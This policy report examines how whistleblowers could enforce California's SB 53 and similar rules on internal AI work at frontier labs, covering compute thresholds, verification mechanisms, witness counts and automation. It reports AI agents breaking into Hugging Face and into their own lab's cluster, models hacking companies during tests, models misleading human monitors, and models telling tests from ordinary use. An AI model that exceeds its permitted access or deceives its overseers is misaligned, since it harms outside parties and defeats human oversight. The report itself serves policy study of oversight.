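# Whistleblowers as the means of enforcing rules on AI work inside labs

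## Rules on AI work inside labs, and who counts as a whistleblower

A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge of an organization who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger there to someone able to act on it. Whistleblower law now addresses AI companies because legislators have begun to regulate work the public never sees: how a company uses models it has not released, how much of its research it hands over to AI systems, and whether it keeps the safety promises it has published. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, is the leading American example. A company can break such a rule without any customer or regulator noticing. Its own staff are the most likely witnesses, so enforcement may depend on whether one of them reports what they saw, and to whom.

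### What a lab does before it releases a model

This report concerns frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training means adjusting a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output, on large clusters of computers. *California SB 53* (2025), an act archived by AGORA, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

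Much of the AI work inside labs comes before any release. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work roughly between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build the simulated environments used to train models. The two jobs overlap a good deal.

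Labs also use new models for these tasks before anyone outside can use them. This is internal deployment, a company's use of an AI model in its own work, often before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at the safety organization Apollo Research, found only scattered public evidence of how long internal deployment lasts. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and finished a speech model called Voice Engine in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024.

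A model inside the lab may also differ from the one customers get. Researchers experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal model might be allowed to read the company's code and to write and run new code, possibly including the code that trains or monitors its successor. Stix and colleagues present much of this as conjecture because outsiders could not check it. They describe review by a human engineer as the best practice for AI-written code, but worry that models will write code faster than engineers can read it.

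AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. It ranges from an engineer asking a model to find a bug to AI systems doing all of the research without humans. In between, one lab employee at the workshop described using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built himself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the case where no human does any of the research "recursive self-improvement".

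Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. A lab that uses a model only for its own research, even for a year, has not deployed it and does not have to publish a transparency report on it, although other parts of the act do cover internal use.

### The rules at issue

Software-level rules govern algorithms, code, research methods or the use of models, while hardware rules govern chips or data centers. Four kinds of software-level rules come up repeatedly below, and their legal standing differs greatly.

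Before any law required it, labs wrote safety frameworks setting out how they would test for dangerous capabilities and what they would do if they found them. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that a lab could release a model that clearly violated its own safety protocol without breaking the law, so whistleblower protections tied to illegal conduct might not cover an employee who reported it. SB 53 closed much of that gap for the largest developers, which must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, and face a civil penalty if they fail to comply with it. California therefore already has an example of **a published commitment made binding by law**. The statute lists the topics a framework must address but leaves most of the content to the company, so a company can limit its enforceable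 obligations by promising little.

Outsiders can detect some breaches of these commitments. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. Anyone can look for a missing document, but a promise about what happens on the lab's own computers is harder for outsiders to check.

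SB 53's **duty to report incidents** is also in force. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The category is narrow, and three of its four kinds require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

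**A limit on what AI research agents may do unsupervised** is harder to find in law. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence.) Stix and colleagues proposed that labs adopt internal usage policies that state who and what may use an advanced internal system and under which conditions, with a dedicated team to enforce them. SB 53 does not itself limit what agents may do unsupervised, but it requires a large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If the developer promises in that description that agents will not do certain things alone, it is bound by the promise, but a vaguer description may leave no limit to enforce.

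The last kind of rule, **a ban on certain research**, is only a proposal. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from an expert panel on strengthening California's AI law. The announcement, in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), includes a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which it describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI called it a ban. The difference matters for enforcement because a cap leaves some of the activity legal, so somebody has to measure how much is taking place. The panel seems to have recognized this, since CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,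 Anthropic releases* lists a companion proposal that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January.

According to Ziosi, New York and Illinois have drawn on California's SB 53. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents.

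### Five things an insider can do

An insider, meaning an employee, former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge of a lab's work, can act on a suspicion in several ways. The law treats these differently, though news coverage tends to call them all whistleblowing. An insider who picks the wrong one can lose the protection that another would have given for disclosing the same facts.

Bommasani and colleagues define whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people who report wrongdoing in an organization. Existing protections usually apply only if the report concerns a qualifying topic and goes through an accepted channel. The five acts differ mostly in their channel.

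SB 53 protects *an internal complaint* if the employee makes it to someone with authority over them, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A complaint to a peer may not qualify. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who uses it a monthly update on the investigation.

*A report to an authority* goes to a public body with power to act. SB 53 names the state Attorney General and federal authorities. Some officials now ask for such reports. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office invited anyone with relevant information to come forward (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has opened a confidential portal for workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI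 companies. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* treats the portal as a warning to employers.

*A leak to the press* may reach more people, and faster, but SB 53 does not list journalists among its recipients. The statute can protect an engineer who gives a document to the Attorney General, but it does not protect the disclosure if she gives the document to a reporter instead.

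*A public resignation* need not disclose anything. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the AI industry and accused Anthropic, his employer, and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) describes an unusually broad reaction in Congress. But the accusation, as reported there, concerned the two companies' general conduct, and an enforcement office would need to know which rule someone broke and when.

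*Cooperation with an outside evaluator* means answering questions from an independent organization that tests a lab's models or checks its safety practices. Employees usually do this with the company's approval, as part of their jobs. An employee takes a risk if she tells the evaluator something her managers want withheld, because SB 53 does not list evaluators among the recipients to whom disclosures are protected. Evaluators also have a reason to be tactful with labs. Rif Saurous, who works at the testing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the work continues.

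SB 53 gives its special whistleblower protections only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other lab employees have to rely on an older, general section of the state's Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves intact. Late amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower provisions, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. Newsom's panel now recommends extending protection to contractors and former employees.

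### From breach to sanction

Suppose a frontier lab has promised in its published framework that no AI agent will start a training run without human approval. An engineer at the lab notices that approvals arrive within a second of each request, at every hour of the night, and traces them to a script that approves everything. The log shows an approval for every run, but no human has looked at any of the requests.

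Nobody has been hurt, no model has deceived anyone, and the training runs may all have been harmless, so there is probably no critical safety incident and no duty to report one to the state. But the lab has broken a promise that SB 53 made legally binding, and perhaps one person knows about it. For that person's knowledge to lead to a penalty for the lab, seven conditions must be met.

| Link | What it requires | In the training-run case |
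|---|---|---|
| Breach | The conduct violates a binding rule | The script approves runs that the lab promised a human would approve |
| Witness | Someone sees the conduct and recognizes it as a violation | The engineer reads the log and knows what the framework promises |
| Decision to report | The witness judges that speaking up is worth the risk | She weighs her job, her equity and her colleagues against a danger that may never materialize |
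| Protection | The law forbids the employer to punish her for this report | Her position depends partly on whether she is a covered employee |
| Recipient | The report reaches someone with the power and competence to act | She can go to a manager, the anonymous channel or the Attorney General |
| Proof | Evidence establishes the breach to a court's satisfaction | The lab may argue that a human approved the script, and so approved every run |
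| Sanction | The penalty is large enough to change what the lab does | Only the Attorney General can seek it, up to $1 million per violation |

Enforcement through whistleblowers can fail at any step. An engineer has to report the violation, and the office that receives her report has to be able to read a training log, so neither protecting her nor staffing the office well is enough on its own.

Enforcement can also begin without a whistleblower, as it did in California's suit against OpenAI. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. By OpenAI's own account, Hugging Face alerted it to the attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal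 policies" when testing its models. The caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes. The state knew about the incident, was willing to act and had a subpoena, but it says it still cannot get the facts it needs. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told CBS, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

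## Why breaches of software-level rules are hard to see from outside

The attack on Hugging Face became public because it hit another company's servers. The script that approves every training run, in the example above, affects nobody outside the lab, and an outsider would have no reason to suspect it exists. People who argue for relying on whistleblowers usually start from cases like the script. They reason that inspectors can find and count chips, but research on algorithms needs few chips, and changing how a lab supervises its AI agents needs none. They conclude that a breach of a software-level rule leaves outsiders little to find, and that employees are the main means of detection.

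Only some breaches of software-level rules are hard to see from outside. Much of the published support for the general claim concerns secret projects under a treaty that nobody has signed, which is a different problem from a well-known company breaking its own rules.

### What chips give away

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, and somebody has to buy, house and power them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the research organization RAND, examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on computing at that scale. An inspector would have to confirm that the owner of a data center used its chips as declared and that nobody was running undeclared work, there or at a hidden site. Power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for all the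 computing a site did. Devices on the network could record the data passing between chips, and satellite images might help a little.

Much of this equipment is unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress on them. But the rules they have in mind at least concern physical hardware, which has a location and uses electricity. The rules leave out anything smaller than thousands of chips used for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects, and much algorithmic research falls below that threshold.

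### How much hardware research takes

The most cited figures come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff helped draft an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because both developers had published unusually full details. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware where he could find it.

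He then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on computing. A cap at the total computation used for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them. So would a cap of eight H100s, Nvidia data-center chips that fit eight to a server.

The costs varied enormously, as five of his entries show. The last column converts his hardware figures, assuming roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second per H100.

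| Innovation | What it does | Total operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The architecture behind current language models | 4 × 10^19 | Under 0.1 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes a standard step of the Transformer faster | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| PTD-P (2021) | Splits one training run across many chips | Negligible | About 480 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Divides computation between model size and data | 1 × 10^23 | No figure |
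| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several words ahead | 4 × 10^23 | No figure |

The "about half" figure needs qualifying because some innovations fall under one cap but not the other. Nine of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list took almost no computation in total, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics and engineers only had to run them briefly. But two of those nine needed the equivalent of more than 300 H100s at once. Only eleven of the 36 are known to have needed both fewer than 10^21 operations and no more than eight H100s' worth of hardware. Thirteen have no hardware figure, and ten of these are among the twelve that used the most computation. One server could therefore probably have produced less than half of the innovations, though even a third of the innovations in two leading models is a lot.

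Barnett lists other limits. Published papers describe the experiments that worked, so his totals leave out failed attempts. The totals also leave out most later tests of whether an idea holds up in larger models. They are therefore a lower bound on the computation researchers used, but the work may have required less, since researchers with less hardware would have economized. He had no data on the internal research of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and did not cover reinforcement learning or other training after the first stage.

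The computing requirements are also rising. Excluding innovations that took almost no computation, the operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If this growth continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, which is still only a tenth to a hundredth of the hardware developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

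Eight H100s fit in a cupboard, but 1,000 need a small data center, so the number of chips a hidden project uses could decide whether anyone finds it. That number hardly matters at a frontier lab, which already owns far more than 1,000 chips and may lawfully run them. A forbidden experiment there would take up a small part of clusters that are busy anyway.

### Scher's ranking

Aaron Scher, Barnett's colleague at MIRI, used the finding in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how governments could enforce a ban on some kinds of AI research. He assumes an international agreement and leaves open which research the agreement would forbid. He calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that would reliably find all such clusters, though he says he did not analyze the question.

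Scher groups 28 mechanisms by target. Eight are for finding covert projects, and twelve are for monitoring organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors. Five check what monitored chips are doing, and three try to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. He orders the mechanisms in each group by priority, based on what he calls an informal assessment of costs and benefits. Whistleblowers come first among the eight for covert projects, ahead of intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, polygraphs and sting operations.

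His case for whistleblowers is four sentences long. He says governments should set up secure channels, including anonymous ones, and offer strong incentives if possible, perhaps modeled on the American program that pays people who report securities fraud. Asylum for a whistleblower's family, he adds, might also help. He does not estimate how often a member of a secret AI project would come forward, and he cites no secret project that a whistleblower exposed. He seems to favor whistleblower channels partly for practical reasons, since he counts them among the easiest mechanisms to set up and the hardest to abuse.

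Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They also describe whistleblower programs as simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of a project's accomplices. A government that wanted to hide a research project would presumably keep the team small and choose loyal members. I would therefore treat Scher's ranking as a reasonable guess by someone who has considered the alternatives, not as evidence that whistleblowers find secret projects.

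### Whether scale gives a project away

As Scher acknowledges, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a team with one server may not know whether its result will hold at scale. Confirming a promising idea takes more chips, which makes the team easier to detect.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the best support for the objection in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, f, meaning that if the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs only C/f. For some innovations f is the same at every scale, but for others it grows with C, so those innovations are worth more to someone with a larger compute budget.

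The team trained small language models, of at most 29 million parameters, and swapped components in and out. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold, and the gain did not seem to grow with scale. The Transformer's advantage was larger and scale-dependent. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time, at an easy performance target and 29 times at a harder one. A mathematical analysis suggested that the gain from adopting the Chinchilla rule for dividing computation between model size and data also depends on scale. When the team extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, all the innovations together gave a 3,360-fold gain, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

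If that is right, a secret team with little hardware would miss most of the benefit of its own discoveries. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a long way, from tiny models to budgets of about 10^22 operations, and they acknowledge that better tuning of the LSTM might narrow the gap. Their study also covers innovations only up to 2023.

Barnett's figures further complicate the objection. The Transformer accounts for most of the scale-dependent gain, yet its inventors ran their experiments on a single machine with eight chips much weaker than H100s. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its advantage at about 77-fold even at 2017 budgets, so noticing it didn't require an enormous cluster. The Chinchilla work took over 2,000 times as much computation. Outsiders might therefore detect a project like Chinchilla from the amount of computation it uses, but miss one like the Transformer.

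*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises another possibility, that researchers confined to small clusters might look for different methods. Researchers usually model AI capability as C = A × T, where C now stands for capability, T for training compute and A for the quality of the algorithms. The paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms add nothing once A exceeds T. Past progress looks more like the second formula than it would if the first were right, but perhaps only because developers kept buying more chips and so looked for methods that suited having more chips. Barnett expects a similar shift in methods under strict caps, although neither he nor the later paper has data on how much researchers would find.

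None of this helps much with a known lab, which can test a forbidden idea at scale on its own clusters. An outsider might see the power consumption, but would have to read the code to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. The size of a run is also a poor guide to the methods used. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a version of Llama 3 that took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. The paper notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

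### Whether a better model gives a lab away

Forbidden research should eventually produce a more capable model, which evaluators could test. If an agreement froze both chips and research, an unexplained jump in test scores would suggest cheating. Scher includes such testing among his mechanisms, with heavy qualifications. Evaluators need access to the model, so the method fails against an entirely secret project. Nobody can yet predict well how much capability a given amount of computing and data should produce, and models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Scher concludes that a surprising score can justify an investigation but not prove a breach.

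The method also depends on the freeze. Labs now lawfully release better models every few months, so there is no flat baseline against which a jump would stand out. Some models may also never reach an outside tester. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems for internal use, possibly for the systems' whole working lives, because a lab that automates its own research has reasons not to share the advantage.

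Test scores are close to useless for checking whether a lab followed a process rule, because a model would score the same whether a human or a script approved its training run.

### When the damage reaches someone else

Some failures do reach outsiders, and the Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest example. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company's own monitoring flagged the attack, and the company reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 entries. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but not whose they were. It said the model behind them might be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available one without any. The model mainly responsible turned out to be an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing.

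OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation. Hugging Face detected the harm but could not have learned this from its logs. The decisions that led to the harm remained inside OpenAI until the company described them.

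People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem about seven weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first internal observation to late May, when a team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. It is less clear whether any of these people knew enough to recognize a breach of a binding rule. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

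The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster, and Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets. That part of the episode had no outside victim, so if the agents had stopped there, the public would have depended on OpenAI or its staff to learn of it.

Companies sometimes report their own breaches. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. But a company that reports itself chooses how much to disclose, and it has less reason to report a breach that harmed nobody.

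Such breaches may be common. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Running a model without safeguards does not always break a rule, and outsiders cannot count how often it happens or check whether the lab had promised to use them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe problems with models that the public had never used. Some of those models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to human monitors, according to a summary in IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. No outside test could have shown this, because outsiders did not have the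 models.

### Secret projects and known labs

Scher's ranking applies to secret projects, where the hard part is discovering that the project exists. Employees and intelligence agencies are plausibly the best sources for this, but investigators can also follow chip rentals, hiring and payments, which provide more leads as the project grows.

It does not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose existence and addresses are public. For declared organizations, Scher prefers automated code review and resident auditors. He does not list whistleblowers as a mechanism there, though he remarks that researchers should know how to report. His paper therefore does not support the claim that employees are the main means of detecting a breach at a known lab.

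The claim can still be true of known labs, but for a different reason. Scher's preferred tools depend on inspectors who have a right to examine code and records, and SB 53 creates no such inspectors. Voluntary access also has gaps. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", but Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the arrangement excludes information about model architectures, which Anthropic considers too likely to leak. Even an evaluator with this access could therefore miss a breach of a rule on architectures.

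Evidence of a process breach often exists inside the lab. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to former employees and others, anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. Under current law, employees are the main means of detecting a breach like the approval script, where a known lab breaks a process rule and nobody outside is harmed. Outsiders can notice when a lab fails to publish a required document or its agents attack another company, so employees are not the main means of detecting those breaches. Giving inspectors a right to read the logs would make enforcement at known labs less dependent on whistleblowers, but it would do little to uncover a secret project, because the inspectors would not know where to go.

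## Which employees would notice a breach, and what automation does to their number

Most employees at a frontier lab would never come across the script that approves every training run. Someone in sales, for example, has no reason to open a training log. An engineer can report the script only if she has access to the log, knows that the lab promised human approval, and realizes that a person couldn't have read and approved each request within a second.

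Each of these conditions rules out some employees. As an invented example, suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff and 250 of them can open the approval log. If 50 of them ever do, and half of those know what the lab's framework promises, 25 possible witnesses remain, and some of them won't notice the timing. The framework is public, but an engineer who has never read it will probably see the script as convenient automation.

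Teaching staff the rules is therefore a cheap way to increase the number who would notice a breach. Scher suggests that governments make sure researchers understand what is forbidden and where to report violations, and compares this to the insider-threat training that American defense contractors give employees with security clearances. Training helps much less if the rule doesn't describe something definite that an employee could recognize.

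### Clear rules and vague rules

Breaches of a promise that no agent will start a training run without human approval are easier to report and investigate than breaches of a ban on "research that materially advances capabilities". An engineer can name the run that broke the promise and point to its entry in the log. The Attorney General's office may need help reading the log, but it knows what to look for.

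Suppose a researcher at a lab under the ban finds a way to train models with 3% less computation. Her team can truthfully call this a cost saving, but the lab can use the saving to train a larger model. A colleague who suspects a breach would have to argue that 3% is material, and the lab could easily find experts to disagree. Important advances can also look narrow at first. The Transformer began as a translation system, so a colleague watching its inventors in 2017 would have seen an improvement in machine translation. Scher acknowledges that the downstream effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

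In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, seven of whom worked at frontier labs at the time. The interviewees disagreed about "red lines" for automated research, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One forecaster said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivated it.

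A lab could keep the approval promise by having one tired employee click "yes" 400 times a night, and an engineer who watched would have no breach to report. A clear rule gives employees something to report, but its drafter has to choose conduct closely connected to the danger.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety framework, has a threshold that leaves more to judgment, a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. On 5 November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential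 RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a company report on where Anthropic stands against the policy.

An Anthropic employee who agreed with Cotra would have only an opinion about an uncertain measurement. Crossing the threshold would not by itself break the policy, so to report a breach, the employee would also have to show that the company had failed to take the steps the policy then requires.

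Employees may also misjudge a threshold like this, even though they are closest to the work. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers, and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. It had raised a similar objection to an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, whose finding on automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cited the organization's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

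Drafters can sometimes make a vague rule workable by adding a procedure. Scher suggests that researchers register their plans with inspectors before starting work. The inspectors would decide in advance which research is forbidden, and an employee would only have to compare the experiment in front of her with the register. An unregistered experiment would break the rule whether or not it advanced capabilities.

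### The chance that at least one witness reports

Suppose n employees have witnessed a breach and each will report it with probability p, independently of the others. Each stays silent with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one report is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each witness independently has a 1% chance of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report is about 87% with 200 witnesses and about 10% with 10. For 10 witnesses to match 200, each would need about an 18% chance of reporting. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has published a measurement of this probability at a frontier lab, and most evidence on why people report comes from other industries.

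The formula assumes that witnesses decide independently, but colleagues at one company do not. Under that assumption, somebody in a large workforce will probably report a breach even if each witness has only a 1% chance of doing so. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that the staff trust their leaders, in which case nobody reports. In the other 10% of cases they have lost that trust, and each witness has a 10% chance of reporting. Each witness's overall chance of reporting is still 1%.

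| Witnesses | Chance of a report if they decide independently | Chance of a report if they share the same trust or distrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 10% |

When witnesses share a reason for silence, adding more of them soon stops raising the chance of a report. In the last column, the whole staff trusts its leaders 90% of the time, so the chance of a report cannot exceed 10%, however many people know. With only ten witnesses, the shared attitude makes less difference because the chance of a report is low even without it.

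Lab employees share several reasons for silence. Many own equity in the company, so a scandal would cost them all money at once. This may matter more at Anthropic while it prepares to list its shares. Many also joined because they believed in the company's mission, and they have friends on the team that would get into trouble. A junior engineer might assume that someone more senior would have spoken up if the approval script were a problem. Senior staff may assume the same of the safety team.

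Field and colleagues found some evidence of a shared outlook. Their interviewees said people with similar affiliations tend to think alike, and some lab researchers said "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. One was impressed that leaders raised worries about self-improving AI without prompting and encouraged staff to discuss them. Open discussion should help employees recognize a danger, but an employee who hears her chief executive describe it may conclude that it is being dealt with. The evidence is limited, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the interviewers did not ask participants whether they would report a breach.

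Two engineers who discover they share a worry may also become more willing to report it, which raises p. A company that discourages such conversations prevents this, even if it never threatens anybody.

One of Scher's proposals seems designed partly to obtain independent judgments. A lab would periodically submit a statement, signed by at least five employees in different divisions, that no forbidden research was under way or planned. A signatory who knew of a breach would have to lie, which is harder than staying silent. Scher models this on American financial law, under which executives certify their company's accounts and face criminal penalties for false statements. He considers the method cheap but expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary, who could presumably choose signatories who didn't know about the breach.

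### Small teams and restricted information

A lab can reduce the number of witnesses without meaning to hide anything. If four people run an experiment and nobody else can see it, the formula gives a 4% chance of a report at p = 1%.

Labs have good reasons to restrict information. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure. A researcher can carry one to a competitor in her head. The obvious precaution is to tell fewer people, but that also leaves fewer potential witnesses to a breach. The former employees who described how freely OpenAI staff could see each other's projects were criticizing the company's security, but the same openness would have helped an employee notice a breach in somebody else's project.

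Some safety proposals involve the same trade-off. Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access to the most advanced internal systems, based on need and possibly security clearance. This would make the systems harder to steal or misuse, but fewer people would be able to see how the lab was using them. The dedicated oversight team they propose would restore a few witnesses, although the company would presumably choose them.

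A lab can keep its methods secret and still have some employees who could notice a breach, if it lets them see how the work is supervised. An engineer can see that no human approved a training run without knowing what the run is for. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to enforcing a ban on certain research, because a witness has to understand the research to recognize a breach.

### Automation

A manager who wants an engineer to break a rule has to ask the engineer, who then becomes a witness. If an AI agent can do the work, the manager may not have to ask anyone. Automation could therefore remove these witnesses, who are the people best placed to report a breach.

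In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research and engineering work AI does, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* covers in detail. The company rated the work on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without a human). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

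Anthropic calls the index a prototype. It based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledges that it used its own models to do the rating. It says that none of the work it measured had reached AL5, so a human still supervised the work that Claude led. But a supervisor who checks a result may see much less than an engineer who writes the code, and one supervisor can oversee work that once needed several engineers.

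In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. According to the company, software checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or roughly 21,000 (calculated from Anthropic's figures). A separate system searches records of completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a human.

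These records could help an investigator, because an agent leaves a written trail that a human engineer might not, but somebody has to read it. The 50 cases are those the system ranks highest, so a serious incident is more likely to reach a human than the raw proportion suggests. But Anthropic designed the system to catch threats from the agents, and an agent that follows a manager's instruction to skip a required approval might not look like a threat.

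METR's investigation suggests that there are still human witnesses. METR found that Anthropic's researchers remain in control and use AI mostly as an assistant, though it saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". McCandlish summarized METR's view as saying that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

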